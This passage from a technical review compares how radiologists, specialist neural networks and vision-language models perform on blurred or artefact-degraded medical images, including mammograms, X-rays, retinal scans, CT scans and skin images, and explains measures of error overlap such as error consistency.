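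This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, and radiologists and networks then seemed about equally sensitive to blur. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In an invented example, blur makes radiologists lose 40 percentage points on microcalcifications and none on soft tissue lesions, while networks lose 15 and 22 points. With 26 microcalcification cases and 30 soft tissue cases, both lose about 19 points on average. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly expect a radiologist and a network to have trouble with the same blurred images.

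### Retraining the networks and blurring parts of the image

The networks had trained only on sharp mammograms, so they could have performed worse on blurred ones because the images were unfamiliar rather than because information was missing. To check, Makino and colleagues retrained the networks on mammograms filtered in the same way as the test images. Retraining helped only slightly on microcalcifications, which suggests that the filter had removed information the networks needed. On soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks distinguished breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, so most of the original drop in performance on these lesions was due to unfamiliarity.

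After retraining, the networks tolerated blur on microcalcifications better than the radiologists did, while blur had little effect on either's performance on soft tissue lesions. Makino and colleagues suggest that the networks' greater tolerance could be a significant advantage in the clinic. But the radiologists had no comparable practice with blurred images, and a hospital would not know in advance how blurred its next mammogram would be.

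The researchers also tested which parts of the image the networks used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without blur, including all those with cancer. In every breast they judged malignant, they drew boxes around the most suspicious regions, up to three in each view. The researchers then blurred the inside of the boxes, everything outside them, or the whole image, and ran the networks trained on sharp mammograms on the results.

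For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes lowered the networks' separability about as much as mild blur across the whole image. At that level of detail, the networks therefore relied mainly on the regions that radiologists found suspicious. As the blur became severe, blurring inside the boxes lowered separability no further, while blurring outside them continued to lower it. For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes lowered separability about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them lowered it less.

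The networks therefore seem to have used fine detail from across the breast when judging soft tissue lesions. The test is somewhat uneven, though, because the boxes were small, so blurring outside them changed far more of the image than blurring inside them. Each radiologist's boxes also left out any cancers that radiologist had missed.

### Does blur really leave radiologists unaffected?

The claim that radiologists lost almost nothing on soft tissue lesions rests on 30 malignant cases. Ten radiologists read each case once, at one of nine settings, which gives about 33 human answers per setting. If radiologists recognised 60% of these cancers, the 95% interval would extend about 17 percentage points either side. The statistical model reduces this uncertainty by using estimates for each case and reader, but the study could still have missed a moderate loss.

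The model may also hide some effects. Its five groups cover all 1,440 breasts, so the soft tissue group must contain benign lesions as well as cancers. A single *γ* applies to both at each blur strength. If blur made cancers look less suspicious and benign lesions look more suspicious, these changes would partly cancel out.

A larger test of radiologists did find some harm from blur. Abdullah, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of simulated motion blur on lesion detection performance*, gave seven experienced readers 248 cases: 62 with malignant masses, 62 with malignant microcalcifications and 124 normal. Each reader saw every case three times, at least two weeks apart: once without blur, once with 0.7 mm of simulated movement and once with 1.5 mm. The readers marked each suspected lesion and rated how suspicious it was. The study did not test any networks.

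| Lesion and blur | Overall score | Cancers found | Normal cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications, none | 0.899 | 97.9% | 84.8% |
| Microcalcifications, 0.7 mm | 0.813 | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Microcalcifications, 1.5 mm | 0.746 | 76.5% | 86.6% |
| Masses, none | 0.905 | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Masses, 0.7 mm | 0.869 | 91.9% | 73.3% |
| Masses, 1.5 mm | 0.862 | 90.5% | 77.6% |

The overall score is the probability that a reader rates a correctly marked lesion as more suspicious than a false mark on a normal case. For microcalcifications, this score fell significantly with each increase in blur. In one case, all seven readers found a microcalcification cluster on the sharp image, three found it at 0.7 mm of blur, and two found it at 1.5 mm.

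For masses, the readers found almost as many cancers in blurred images as in sharp ones, which agrees with Makino and colleagues. But the overall score fell significantly at both levels of blur. This score depends on the suspicion ratings, so it can fall when readers become less sure of real masses or more worried about normal tissue. A yes-or-no answer, like those in Makino and colleagues' study, changes only if such a shift is large enough. Abdullah and colleagues also collected 434 readings of masses at each level of blur, which makes small losses easier to detect. Together, the two studies suggest that blur reduces radiologists' performance much less on soft tissue lesions than on microcalcifications, but probably reduces it somewhat on both.

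Radiologists' own judgements show the same difference. Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021), in *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, showed 15 radiologists increasingly degraded versions of 45 mammograms and asked for the worst version they would still accept. On a scale from 1 (the original) to 7, the median answer for lost sharpness was 3.5 for cases with calcifications and 5 for soft tissue cases, which included normal breasts. The radiologists knew where each lesion was, so their answers show how much degradation they would accept, not whether they would have found the lesions.

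Motion blur is a practical problem in breast screening. The breast can move when the patient breathes or when the paddle compressing it settles. Abdullah and colleagues cite research that estimated paddle movement at up to 1.7 mm, and a screening service that had to call back 0.86% of the women it screened because of blurred images. Readers do not reliably agree on which images are blurred. *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* (2024) cites an experiment with simulated blur in which agreement between readers averaged 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

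The main tests by Makino and colleagues and by Abdullah and colleagues used mammograms with simulated blur, which covered the whole image and spread in every direction. Real movement has a direction and may affect only part of the breast. Abdullah and colleagues asked five practitioners to tell 20 real examples of blur from 20 simulated ones, and the practitioners were wrong 34% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% errors, so they could partly tell the two apart, although the researchers took the result as evidence that the two look alike.

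### Is the detail that radiologists ignore spurious?

A spurious feature is correlated with disease in the training images but is not a sign of it. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that learned to associate surgeons' pen marks with melanoma, which raised its false alarm rate by 40% when others tested it. If the fine detail in soft tissue cases is spurious, a network that uses it could fail at another hospital, but if it is a real sign of cancer, removing the network's dependence on it might discard useful information.

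The researchers' position changed over time. *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues, March 2020) tested the same two network designs without radiologists. It argued that mammogram classifiers should be somewhat sensitive to low-pass filtering, since the filter removes microcalcifications. The November 2020 preprint of the radiologist study, by Makino and colleagues, described the fine detail that networks used for soft tissue lesions as "clearly spurious", but left open whether the extra detail used for microcalcifications was spurious or represented new signs of disease. The journal version concludes only that radiologists and networks use different features for soft tissue lesions, and that the results for microcalcifications are inconclusive.

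Contrary to the preprint's argument, the fact that radiologists managed without the fine detail does not make it spurious. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia equally well from a radiograph or from the sound of the lungs, without either sign being spurious. Similarly, the retraining result shows that networks can learn to do without fine detail in soft tissue cases, but not that the detail is misleading.

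The preprint also proposed that the networks relied on the borders of lesions, while radiologists relied on the bright areas inside them. Borders are often hard to see in dense breasts, so relying on them would be a weakness. But this explanation seems to fit poorly with the blurring results, because most of a lesion's border should lie inside the boxes that radiologists drew, and blurring outside the boxes did more harm than blurring inside them. The journal version does not repeat the explanation.

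There is good evidence that fine detail outside a lesion can be a real sign of cancer. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second and asked how abnormal each one looked. The radiologists recognised abnormal cases more often than chance but could not locate the abnormality. In one experiment, they saw the images unfiltered, with only coarse structure, or with only fine detail.

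Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, measured performance by *d*′, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate after converting both to standard normal units. Pure guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The results were 1.06 for whole images, 0.96 with only fine detail and 0.26 with only coarse structure. For an unbiased viewer with equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases, these correspond to about 70%, 68% and 55% correct.

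Evans and colleagues then showed radiologists small patches of breast tissue that contained no lesion. The radiologists could still distinguish between patches from women with cancer and patches from healthy women, with a *d*′ of 0.33 to 0.40, even when the patch came from the breast opposite the cancer. The signal is weak, since they were correct roughly 57% of the time, but it seems to be spread throughout the tissue. Ratings of breast density, a known risk factor for cancer, did not explain the signal.

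This resembles what Makino and colleagues found in the networks, which used fine detail scattered beyond the regions that radiologists mark. It also suggests why blur had so little effect on the radiologists in their study. A radiologist with half a second to look depends on the general texture, which blur destroys, but one with unlimited time can find the mass, which remains visible after the texture is gone.

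People may also be unable to use this signal consistently. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists twice rated the same mammograms after seeing each for half a second. Only 13 met the minimum standard for agreement with their own earlier ratings, and agreement between radiologists was poor. A network gives the same image the same rating each time and can combine weak evidence from the whole breast, so it might use the signal better than a person.

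Raat and Evans found that removing the coarsest structure and brightening the rest helped 34 radiologists recognise mammograms taken up to three years before a cancer became visible. This supports the idea that fine detail contains early signs of cancer, but filters with cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per degree of vision helped, while those at 1 and 2 did not. This irregular pattern may be partly due to chance, because only some of the radiologists saw each filter and each set included just 20 early mammograms.

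This doesn't prove that the networks had learned the same signal. On whole images, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues measured the networks' AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The zooming design scored 0.91 on normal images, 0.87 with only coarse structure and 0.59 with only fine detail, nearly the reverse of the radiologists' half-second results. However, images with only fine detail look very different from the networks' training data, which may partly explain the low score.

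A test at a second hospital would help to settle whether the fine detail that networks use reflects changes in the tissue. All the images in both network studies came from New York University's breast screening dataset, so a network could have learned a quirk of the local scanners or image processing that also appeared in the test exams. Researchers could train one network on sharp images and another on blurred ones, then compare them on mammograms from scanners that produced none of the training images. The network trained on sharp images should keep any advantage it had if the detail reflects tissue changes, but that advantage should shrink or reverse if the detail is a local quirk.

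### Newer mammography systems

No one appears to have repeated the blur comparison with newer systems, although several studies have compared such systems with radiologists on ordinary mammograms. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) introduced VersaMammo, a specialist model, and tested it against six radiologists on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a breast image looks. VersaMammo scored 52.9% on a measure that averages performance over the categories, compared with 51.1% for the most senior radiologists. Because it roughly matched experienced readers on ordinary images, it would be a good candidate for a new test with blur.

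*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared four general conversational models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three radiologists. It tested whether marking the lesion helped the models, but it did not test the effect of blur. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged malignancy correctly in 52.8% of cases on another set of mammograms, and gives 82.3% for the specialist model Mammo-CLIP. If half the cases were malignant, GPT-5 did barely better than chance, so a useful blur test would need a stronger general model.

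Makino and colleagues published their radiologists' and networks' answers, but the mammograms are private. Other researchers can reanalyse the original comparison, but to add a new model they would need access to those images or a new group of radiologists to read hundreds of blurred exams.

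## General, medical and specialist models on degraded scans

Makino and colleagues tested no vision-language models, but other researchers have tested general and medical ones on degraded scans. The medical models have extra training on medical images and text. Neither group is consistently more sensitive to degradation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are both general models, but on the same questions one lost 36 points and the other about six. Many of the models that seem stable, including several medical ones, already scored close to chance on the original images.

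The chest radiograph audit, which hid part of each image, appears to be the only published study that gave the same degraded scans to a conversational model, a specialist network and clinicians.

### Weak artefacts on three kinds of scan

An artefact in a medical image is a distortion caused by the scanner, the operator or the patient's movement. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) added artefacts to 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays. Half the images of each kind showed disease. The retinal scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image a cross-section of the retina.

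The five artefacts were noise, patient motion, cropping, rotation and a "bias field", a gradual change in brightness across the image. Weak versions left the scan readable, and strong versions were meant to make diagnosis impossible. The general models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. The medical models were MedGemma, a conversational model, and BiomedCLIP, which matches images to text. All the models received the same clean and altered images. The comparison included no clinicians or specialist networks.

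| Scan | Clean accuracy | Relative fall, weak artefacts | Fall in points | Share of margin over 50% lost | Unreadable images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | 3.34% | about 2 | about 15% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | 9.06% | about 5 | about 53% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | 10.46% | about 6 | about 61% | 11.5% |

Always giving the same answer would score 50%, and the models scored only about ten points above that on clean X-rays. Weak artefacts lowered their X-ray score by six points. On X-rays and OCT scans, the artefacts removed more than half of the models' advantage over always giving the same answer. These shares are rough because they apply an average fall to an average score.

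The averages also combine very different models. MedGemma classified most images as normal and Llama 3.2 classified most as diseased, so both scored near 50% and their accuracy had little room to fall. BiomedCLIP was the most accurate model on clean X-rays, at 76.0%, but weak noise reduced its accuracy to 46.6% (95% interval 42.5% to 51.0%), a relative fall of 38.5%. The noise may therefore have removed all the useful information the model had been getting from the image. On MRI scans, weak noise slightly raised BiomedCLIP's accuracy.

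The wording of the question also affected the results. On X-rays with motion artefacts, GPT-4o found 80.9% of the diseased cases when it had to answer in one word, but 33.1% when asked to reason step by step. It refused to answer more often when it could write freely, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong, so the lower figure reflects refusals rather than a weaker ability to detect disease.

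### When an artefact raised accuracy

Cropping raised the newer Claude model's accuracy on brain scans to 73.9%, a relative gain of 13.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background, so the tumour, which is usually large and central, filled more of the image. A bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same scans by 8.9%, probably because some models refused fewer questions when the image had an artefact, which doesn't measure how well they interpreted it.

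BiomedCLIP's results on noisy MRI scans show why accuracy alone can mislead. Noise raised the model's accuracy from 77.0% to 80.1% but cut the share of tumours it found from 95% to 78%. For 100 scans with tumours and 100 without, those figures imply that false alarms fell from about 41 to 18 while missed tumours rose from 5 to 22. The noise had made the model more inclined to answer "normal", which a hospital screening for tumours would probably consider a serious deterioration.

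On chest X-rays, by contrast, artefacts led the Claude models to find more of the diseased cases but made them less accurate overall, probably because they mistook the artefacts for disease. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, and several lung diseases appear as pale patches, so anything that lightens the image can resemble disease.

The models seldom flagged strongly damaged images as unreadable (last column of the table). This is partly because some of the chosen artefacts, such as rotation, leave most of the information in a scan intact. The older Claude model flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. The answer format mattered here too. The newer Claude model flagged 5.1% of the noisy MRI scans when it could reply only with a category, and 62.9% when it could answer freely.

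Cheng and colleagues also used retinal photographs with natural defects. The clear and poor photographs came from different patients, so the images were similar but not the same. MedGemma's accuracy at detecting diabetic eye disease was 41% lower, in relative terms, on the poor but readable photographs than on the clear ones. It also flagged 78% of the unreadable photographs, more than any other model. The scoring counted a quality warning as a wrong diagnosis, so some of MedGemma's apparent loss may come from warnings that a doctor would have welcomed.

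### General and medical models on the same questions

*MedFM-Robust* compares conversational models more directly by testing two general and three medical ones on questions about the same scans and other medical images. Of its 40 corruptions, 28 imitate the faults of a particular kind of equipment, such as streaks from metal implants in CT or acoustic shadows in ultrasound. The benchmark sets severity by structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. The mildest level keeps similarity above 0.90, and the most severe lowers it to between 0.50 and 0.59.

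Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.0% on clean images to 30.9% on degraded ones, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to about 44%. The medical models were about as stable as GPT-4o-mini, and MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. Gemini had further to fall because it started higher, but that can't fully explain the drop, since its final score was well below GPT-4o-mini's. Refusals might account for some of the drop, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' X-ray test, but *MedFM-Robust* does not separate them from wrong answers.

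Motion blur and Gaussian blur were the worst corruptions for these questions in the benchmark, lowering scores by around eight points on average. That average probably excludes Gemini, whose 36-point loss would have raised it further. Someone choosing a model from the ranking of corruptions alone would therefore miss the large drop in one of the five.

The two general models' results differ so much that we can't tell from them how general training affects robustness. Gemini and MedGemma also differ in size, design and much else besides medical training. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a better design in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, but didn't degrade the images. They compared 18 models across 12 datasets and paired each medical model with a general one of the same family and similar size, such as MedGemma with Gemma 3.

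The medical models' advantage was inconsistent. It was clearest on the kinds of scan included in their medical training, and general models often matched them after a small amount of extra training. Medical models therefore don't reliably score higher on clean scans, even if they lose less accuracy on degraded ones. Repeating Zhong and colleagues' paired comparison on degraded scans would isolate the effect of medical training.

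### Scores with little room to fall

Some models that match images to text scored so low on clean scans that corruption could hardly reduce their accuracy further. Imam and colleagues tested several on MediMeta-C, their own set of corrupted medical images, and on MedMNIST-C, an earlier set of low-resolution images. They also trained BiomedCLIP further on a tenth of the available clean training images to make a new model, RobustMedCLIP. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then average accuracy over all corruptions and severities in MediMeta-C. Each row uses the same test images for all three models.

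| Image and number of possible answers | CLIP (general) | BiomedCLIP (medical) | RobustMedCLIP (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 8 | 17.8 → 18.4 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays, 3 | 37.5 → 37.0 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Mammograms, 2 | 41.1 → 42.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Retinal photographs, 2 | 78.3 → 78.8 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 79.4 → 71.6 |
| Retinal OCT, 4 | 24.3 → 24.9 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 48.2 |

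Accuracy drop alone is misleading here. CLIP and BiomedCLIP lost almost no accuracy when images were corrupted, but BiomedCLIP identified fewer blood cells than random guessing among eight types would (12.5%), so its stability has no practical value. RobustMedCLIP lost 37 points but was still right five times as often as BiomedCLIP on the corrupted images.

Several scores change so little between clean and corrupted images that the model must have been giving nearly the same answer to every image. On retinal photographs, BiomedCLIP scored exactly 20.94% on clean images and the same with five of the seven corruptions. If it always gave one of the two possible answers, always giving the other would score 79.06%. RobustMedCLIP scored 79.38% on clean photographs, which is only two more correct answers out of 640, and its average on corrupted photographs was more than seven points below 79.06%.

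The mammogram results look similar. UniMedCLIP, another medical model, scored 39.57% on clean mammograms and under every corruption, which is the score for giving one answer to every image. Giving the other answer every time would score 60.43%, and RobustMedCLIP got only one more image right than that, out of 326. RobustMedCLIP's steady score on corrupted mammograms is therefore not evidence that it can read them. CLIP's 78% on retinal photographs is also slightly below the score for the better constant answer.

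Medical models lose accuracy on degraded scans when they were accurate on clean ones. On the low-resolution chest X-rays, MedCLIP, a medical model whose training data typically includes chest X-rays, scored 80.1% on clean images and 53.4% on corrupted ones. CLIP fell from 56.3% to 48.0%. MedCLIP was more sensitive to the corruption, losing about three times as many points, but it was still more accurate than CLIP on the corrupted images.

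Imam and colleagues describe RobustMedCLIP as more robust because they compare its total errors on corrupted images with CLIP's. On blood cells, its errors came to 70% of CLIP's. This comparison helps in choosing a model, but the 37-point drop in accuracy is more useful to someone who has seen a model get 80% of clean images right and needs to know how far to trust it on a noisy one.

### Why fine-tuning can raise accuracy and losses together

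Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. RobustMedCLIP shows its effect on blood cells as the share of clean training images grows:

| Training images used | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 15.1 |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% | 34.2 |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 37.3 |

Training on 3% of the images instead of 1% raised the model's score by 20 points on clean images but by only one point on corrupted images. Going from 7% to 10% raised it by nearly seven points on clean images and lowered it by two on corrupted ones. Much of what the model learned from the extra training images evidently helped only on clean images.

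An invented example shows how this can happen. A network must sort scans into two equally common classes, using a coarse shape and a fine texture. The usefulness of each cue is *d*′, the distance between the two class averages divided by the cue's random variation. A network that relies on a cue with a given *d*′ gets a share

accuracy = Φ(*d*′ / 2)

of the scans right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let *d*′ be 1 for shape and 2 for texture. Before fine-tuning, the network uses only shape and scores Φ(0.5), or 69%.

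Fine-tuning on clean scans teaches a network to weight each cue by its usefulness, so it adds the shape cue to twice the texture cue. The combined *d*′ is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and accuracy rises to 87%. If noise then replaces the texture with random variation of the same size, the shape still separates the classes by 1, but the sum has a standard deviation of 2.24. The *d*′ falls to 1 / 2.24 = 0.45 and accuracy falls to 59%, compared with 69% for the network that never learned to use texture.

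In this example, blur would do less harm than noise. If it turned the texture into the same flat grey in every scan, the texture would add no random variation, and both networks could still score 69% from the shape. RobustMedCLIP's blood cell results partly fit this. The model scored 19% and 32% under the two kinds of noise, and 44% and 64% under the two kinds of blur. Pixelation also removes fine detail, but it lowered the score to 24%, which the example doesn't explain.

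In *MedFM-Robust*, accuracy fell most when fine-tuned models had to draw a box around a finding. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and its successor MedGemma-1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression and Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, by about 33 points each. The general models were not fine-tuned for this task and scored between 0% and 10%, so their accuracy could not fall much.

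*MedFM-Robust* attributes the losses to fine-tuning, but the task may be partly responsible. The benchmark scores boxes by much the same half-overlap rule as the road detector tests, so a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Captions, which the models wrote without fine-tuning, lost less than 7% of their score. But that score measures how much wording a caption shares with a reference caption, so a caption can name the wrong disease and lose little of its score. Testing the same model on the same task before and after fine-tuning would separate the effects of fine-tuning and task, but no untuned model could do the box task well enough.

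Fine-tuning does not have to make a model more fragile. *MedFM-Robust* also tested two specialist networks, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, that outline organs and lesions. It compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a network's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the cheaper method behind both RobustMedCLIP and the box-drawing models. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

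*W*′ = *W* + *AB*.

Corruption lowered the overlap with the true area, measured from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.025 after full fine-tuning and 0.048 after LoRA. Full fine-tuning also gave higher scores on clean images, so in this test the more accurate networks were also more robust. Most of the difference in robustness came from SAM-Med2D. For MedSAM, ordinary corruptions lowered the overlap by 0.021 after full fine-tuning and 0.025 after LoRA, a difference too small to favor either method.

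The quality of the training images also matters. When Makino and colleagues retrained their mammogram networks on blurred images, most of the loss on soft tissue lesions disappeared. RobustMedCLIP was trained only on clean examples, so nothing in its training penalized reliance on details that noise destroys.

### Specialist networks on CT scans and tissue slides

A CT scanner images the body as a stack of slices. A lower radiation dose adds noise to the images, and thicker slices blend more tissue together. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, simulated both effects on 21 lung scans and ran a specialist network on five versions of each scan to detect nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The scans contained 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked.

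| Version | Nodules found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Half dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| Quarter dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise, because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose. But random noise raises some points and lowers others, so a nodule's average brightness stays the same. Thick slices do change that brightness, because they average the nodule with other tissue. A 3 mm nodule in a 5 mm slice is averaged with at least 2 mm of other tissue, so it keeps at most 60% of its contrast. The network performed worse at 5 mm whether its confidence threshold was low or high.

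The study is a small pilot, and a difference of four or five nodules between versions could be due to chance. Soliman attributes the low starting figure to the network's unfamiliarity with the scans. However, the network was trained on LUNA16, which was drawn from the same collection as the test scans, so something else in the set-up may have gone wrong. In one scan, the network missed all ten nodules even in the original version. The study does not report false alarms or how radiologists performed on the same altered scans. The noise and slice thickness were simulated, and real low-dose scans have a more complicated noise pattern.

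In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) tested a specialist network that detects prostate cancer on tissue slides. They cut digitised slides into small patches and kept only those the network had classified correctly. Each degraded patch could then be compared with its own clean version, but accuracy could only fall because it started at 100%.

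At two levels of blur that pathologists still find tolerable, the network missed 0.7% and 4.95% of the tumour patches it had previously recognised. A pathologist looking at a slightly blurred slide would have had no reason to expect these misses. Many of the patches the network missed at stronger blur contained very little tumour, or tumour that closely resembled healthy tissue. The study did not measure pathologists' accuracy on the same patches, so some pathologists might have missed them too.

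Extra brightness or contrast hurt network performance unusually badly on one of the six sets of slides. The operator had adjusted the scanner for that set by eye until the slides looked good, while the other scanners used the manufacturer's settings. Adjusting images to suit a person can evidently make a network less robust to further changes.

These specialist networks can't be ranked against the vision-language models because their tasks differed. The nodule detector had to find small objects in a three-dimensional scan, the prostate network classified patches it had already got right, and the vision-language models answered questions about whole images.

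### Clinicians and networks on poor retinal images

*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) compares a deep learning algorithm with human graders on 19,408 photographs from screening for diabetic eye disease, taken with eight kinds of camera. Of these, 4,057 were ungradable, meaning too poor for a reliable diagnosis. The algorithm found more of the disease and raised fewer false alarms than the graders did, on both gradable and ungradable photographs. The two sets of photographs came from different eyes, so the results don't show how much poor quality reduced the accuracy of the algorithm or the graders. The correct diagnosis is also less certain for ungradable photographs.

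A smaller study of screening in general practice, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), calculated results with and without the images that human quality controllers had rejected. With every image included, the software identified 14 of the 19 patients whom human graders considered diseased. Without the rejected images, it identified 12 of 15. It therefore found two of the four cases in the rejected images, but four cases are far too few to measure any loss of sensitivity.

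Studies that enhance poor images suggest that image quality had been limiting clinicians' accuracy. In *Image harmonization and deep learning automated classification of plus disease* (2023), physicians identified a sign of severe eye disease in premature babies significantly more accurately on processed images than on the originals, though a specialist network still outperformed them. *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening* (2023) reports that enhancement improved diagnosis by both clinicians and AI models. It also found defects in 58.3% of about two million infant retinal photographs. Poor images are common in this field because babies move while being photographed.

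Many comparisons leave out the worst images, and the result depends on who decides which ones to exclude. In *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2024), software rejected the photographs of 20 of 327 patients for poor quality, although human experts had graded them. The comparison of diagnoses covered only the other 307 patients, so it missed the cases where the experts may have had an advantage.

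*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports the opposite disagreement in a screening programme in India, where human graders rejected images of 50 eyes out of 686 and the software accepted nearly all of them. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, which clouds the view of the retina. But *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a Thai programme in which adjudicators reviewed a sample of disputes between graders and the algorithm over whether a photograph was gradable for diabetic eye disease, and sided with the algorithm 70.9% of the time.

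### Dermatologists and networks on poor skin images

Dermatologists have sometimes done better than networks on low-quality skin images. *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* (2021) compared three dermatologists with several specialist networks on the same magnified images of skin lesions, some of which were out of focus or contained air bubbles. The dermatologists did better overall than every network, but they had an unfair advantage because they recognised some lesions from examining the patients. The networks had been trained on images from other devices, so unfamiliar equipment may have caused their difficulties as much as poor focus did.

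In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed 190 images that five specialist networks had all got wrong and 80 that all five had got right. Their diagnoses were correct 29.6% of the time on the first group and 66.2% on the second. The groups contained different proportions of each disease, but there was also a gap among melanomas alone, where the dermatologists' majority diagnosis identified 90% of those the networks had recognised and 53% of those the networks had missed.

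Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary cause of these shared failures, and blurred images were more common in the difficult group. But the dermatologists judged only 18 of the 270 images to be of poor quality, and the researchers removed those from the difficult group before calculating the results. The dermatologists therefore did badly on images they had considered good enough to read, so most of the difficulty must come from the lesions or from something less obvious than blur.

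## Whether models and people fail on the same images

In Cino and colleagues' study, dermatologists did worse on skin images that every network had got wrong, so some images must be hard for both people and networks. But the study left out images that only some of the networks got wrong. Researchers need a network's and an expert's answers to every image in an unselected set to measure how far their errors overlap.

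A model and a person can be similar in their accuracy, in which images they get wrong, and in the wrong answers they give. They may get the same image wrong but mistake it for different things. A model's error is human-like if people also tend to get the image wrong, and non-human if they get it right.

### Measuring the overlap

In this invented example, a driver and a model each name the main object in ten foggy frames.

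| Frame | Correct answer | Driver | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | car, bus, cyclist, truck | all correct | all correct |
| 5 | car | car | truck |
| 6 | cyclist | car | cyclist |
| 7 | bus | truck | truck |
| 8 | car | truck | truck |
| 9 | truck | bus | bus |
| 10 | cyclist | bus | truck |

Both have an accuracy of 50%. They are both right on four frames and both wrong on four, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.8. Viewers with unrelated errors would also agree on some frames by chance. If their accuracies are *p*_A and *p*_B, the expected agreement is

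*p*ₑ = *p*_A *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B),

which is 0.5 here. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is

EC = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

A value of 1 means the viewers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Misclassification agreement applies the same formula to the wrong answers, using only the images that both the person and the model got wrong. On frames 7 to 10, the driver and the model gave the same wrong answer three times out of four, an observed agreement of 0.75. The driver's answers were "truck" twice and "bus" twice, and the model's were "truck" three times and "bus" once. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, and misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.5)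 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Ten frames are far too few for a real study, because the 95% interval for this error consistency is about 0.6 ± 0.5. With 400 frames and the same proportions, it would be about 0.6 ± 0.08.

It can help to convert error consistency into a share of errors. If both viewers are wrong on a share *q* of the images, the share of one viewer's errors that the other also makes is

*q* + EC × (1 − *q*).

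With an error consistency of 0.4, two viewers who are each wrong on 10% of images share 46% of their errors, and two who are each wrong on half the images share 70%.

Error consistency can be high even if neither viewer sees anything. Suppose dense fog leads a driver and a model to answer "going ahead" to every question about another car. They will be wrong about exactly the same turning cars, so their error consistency will be 1. Calculating it separately for turning cars and cars going ahead prevents this, because the result is then 0 or undefined.

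Mixing easy and hard images also inflates error consistency. Suppose two viewers each score 95% on lightly blurred images and 10% on the same number of heavily blurred ones, with unrelated errors within each group. Their error consistency over the whole set is 0.72, entirely because both do much worse on heavy blur.

### A scale of difficulty based on people

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distortions by how difficult people find them, to separate easy images from hard ones. They reanalysed an existing dataset in which people sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories in a laboratory. The dataset covers 65 conditions, each a single strength of one distortion, with four participants per condition. The distortions include noise, low contrast, and filters that remove fine or coarse detail.

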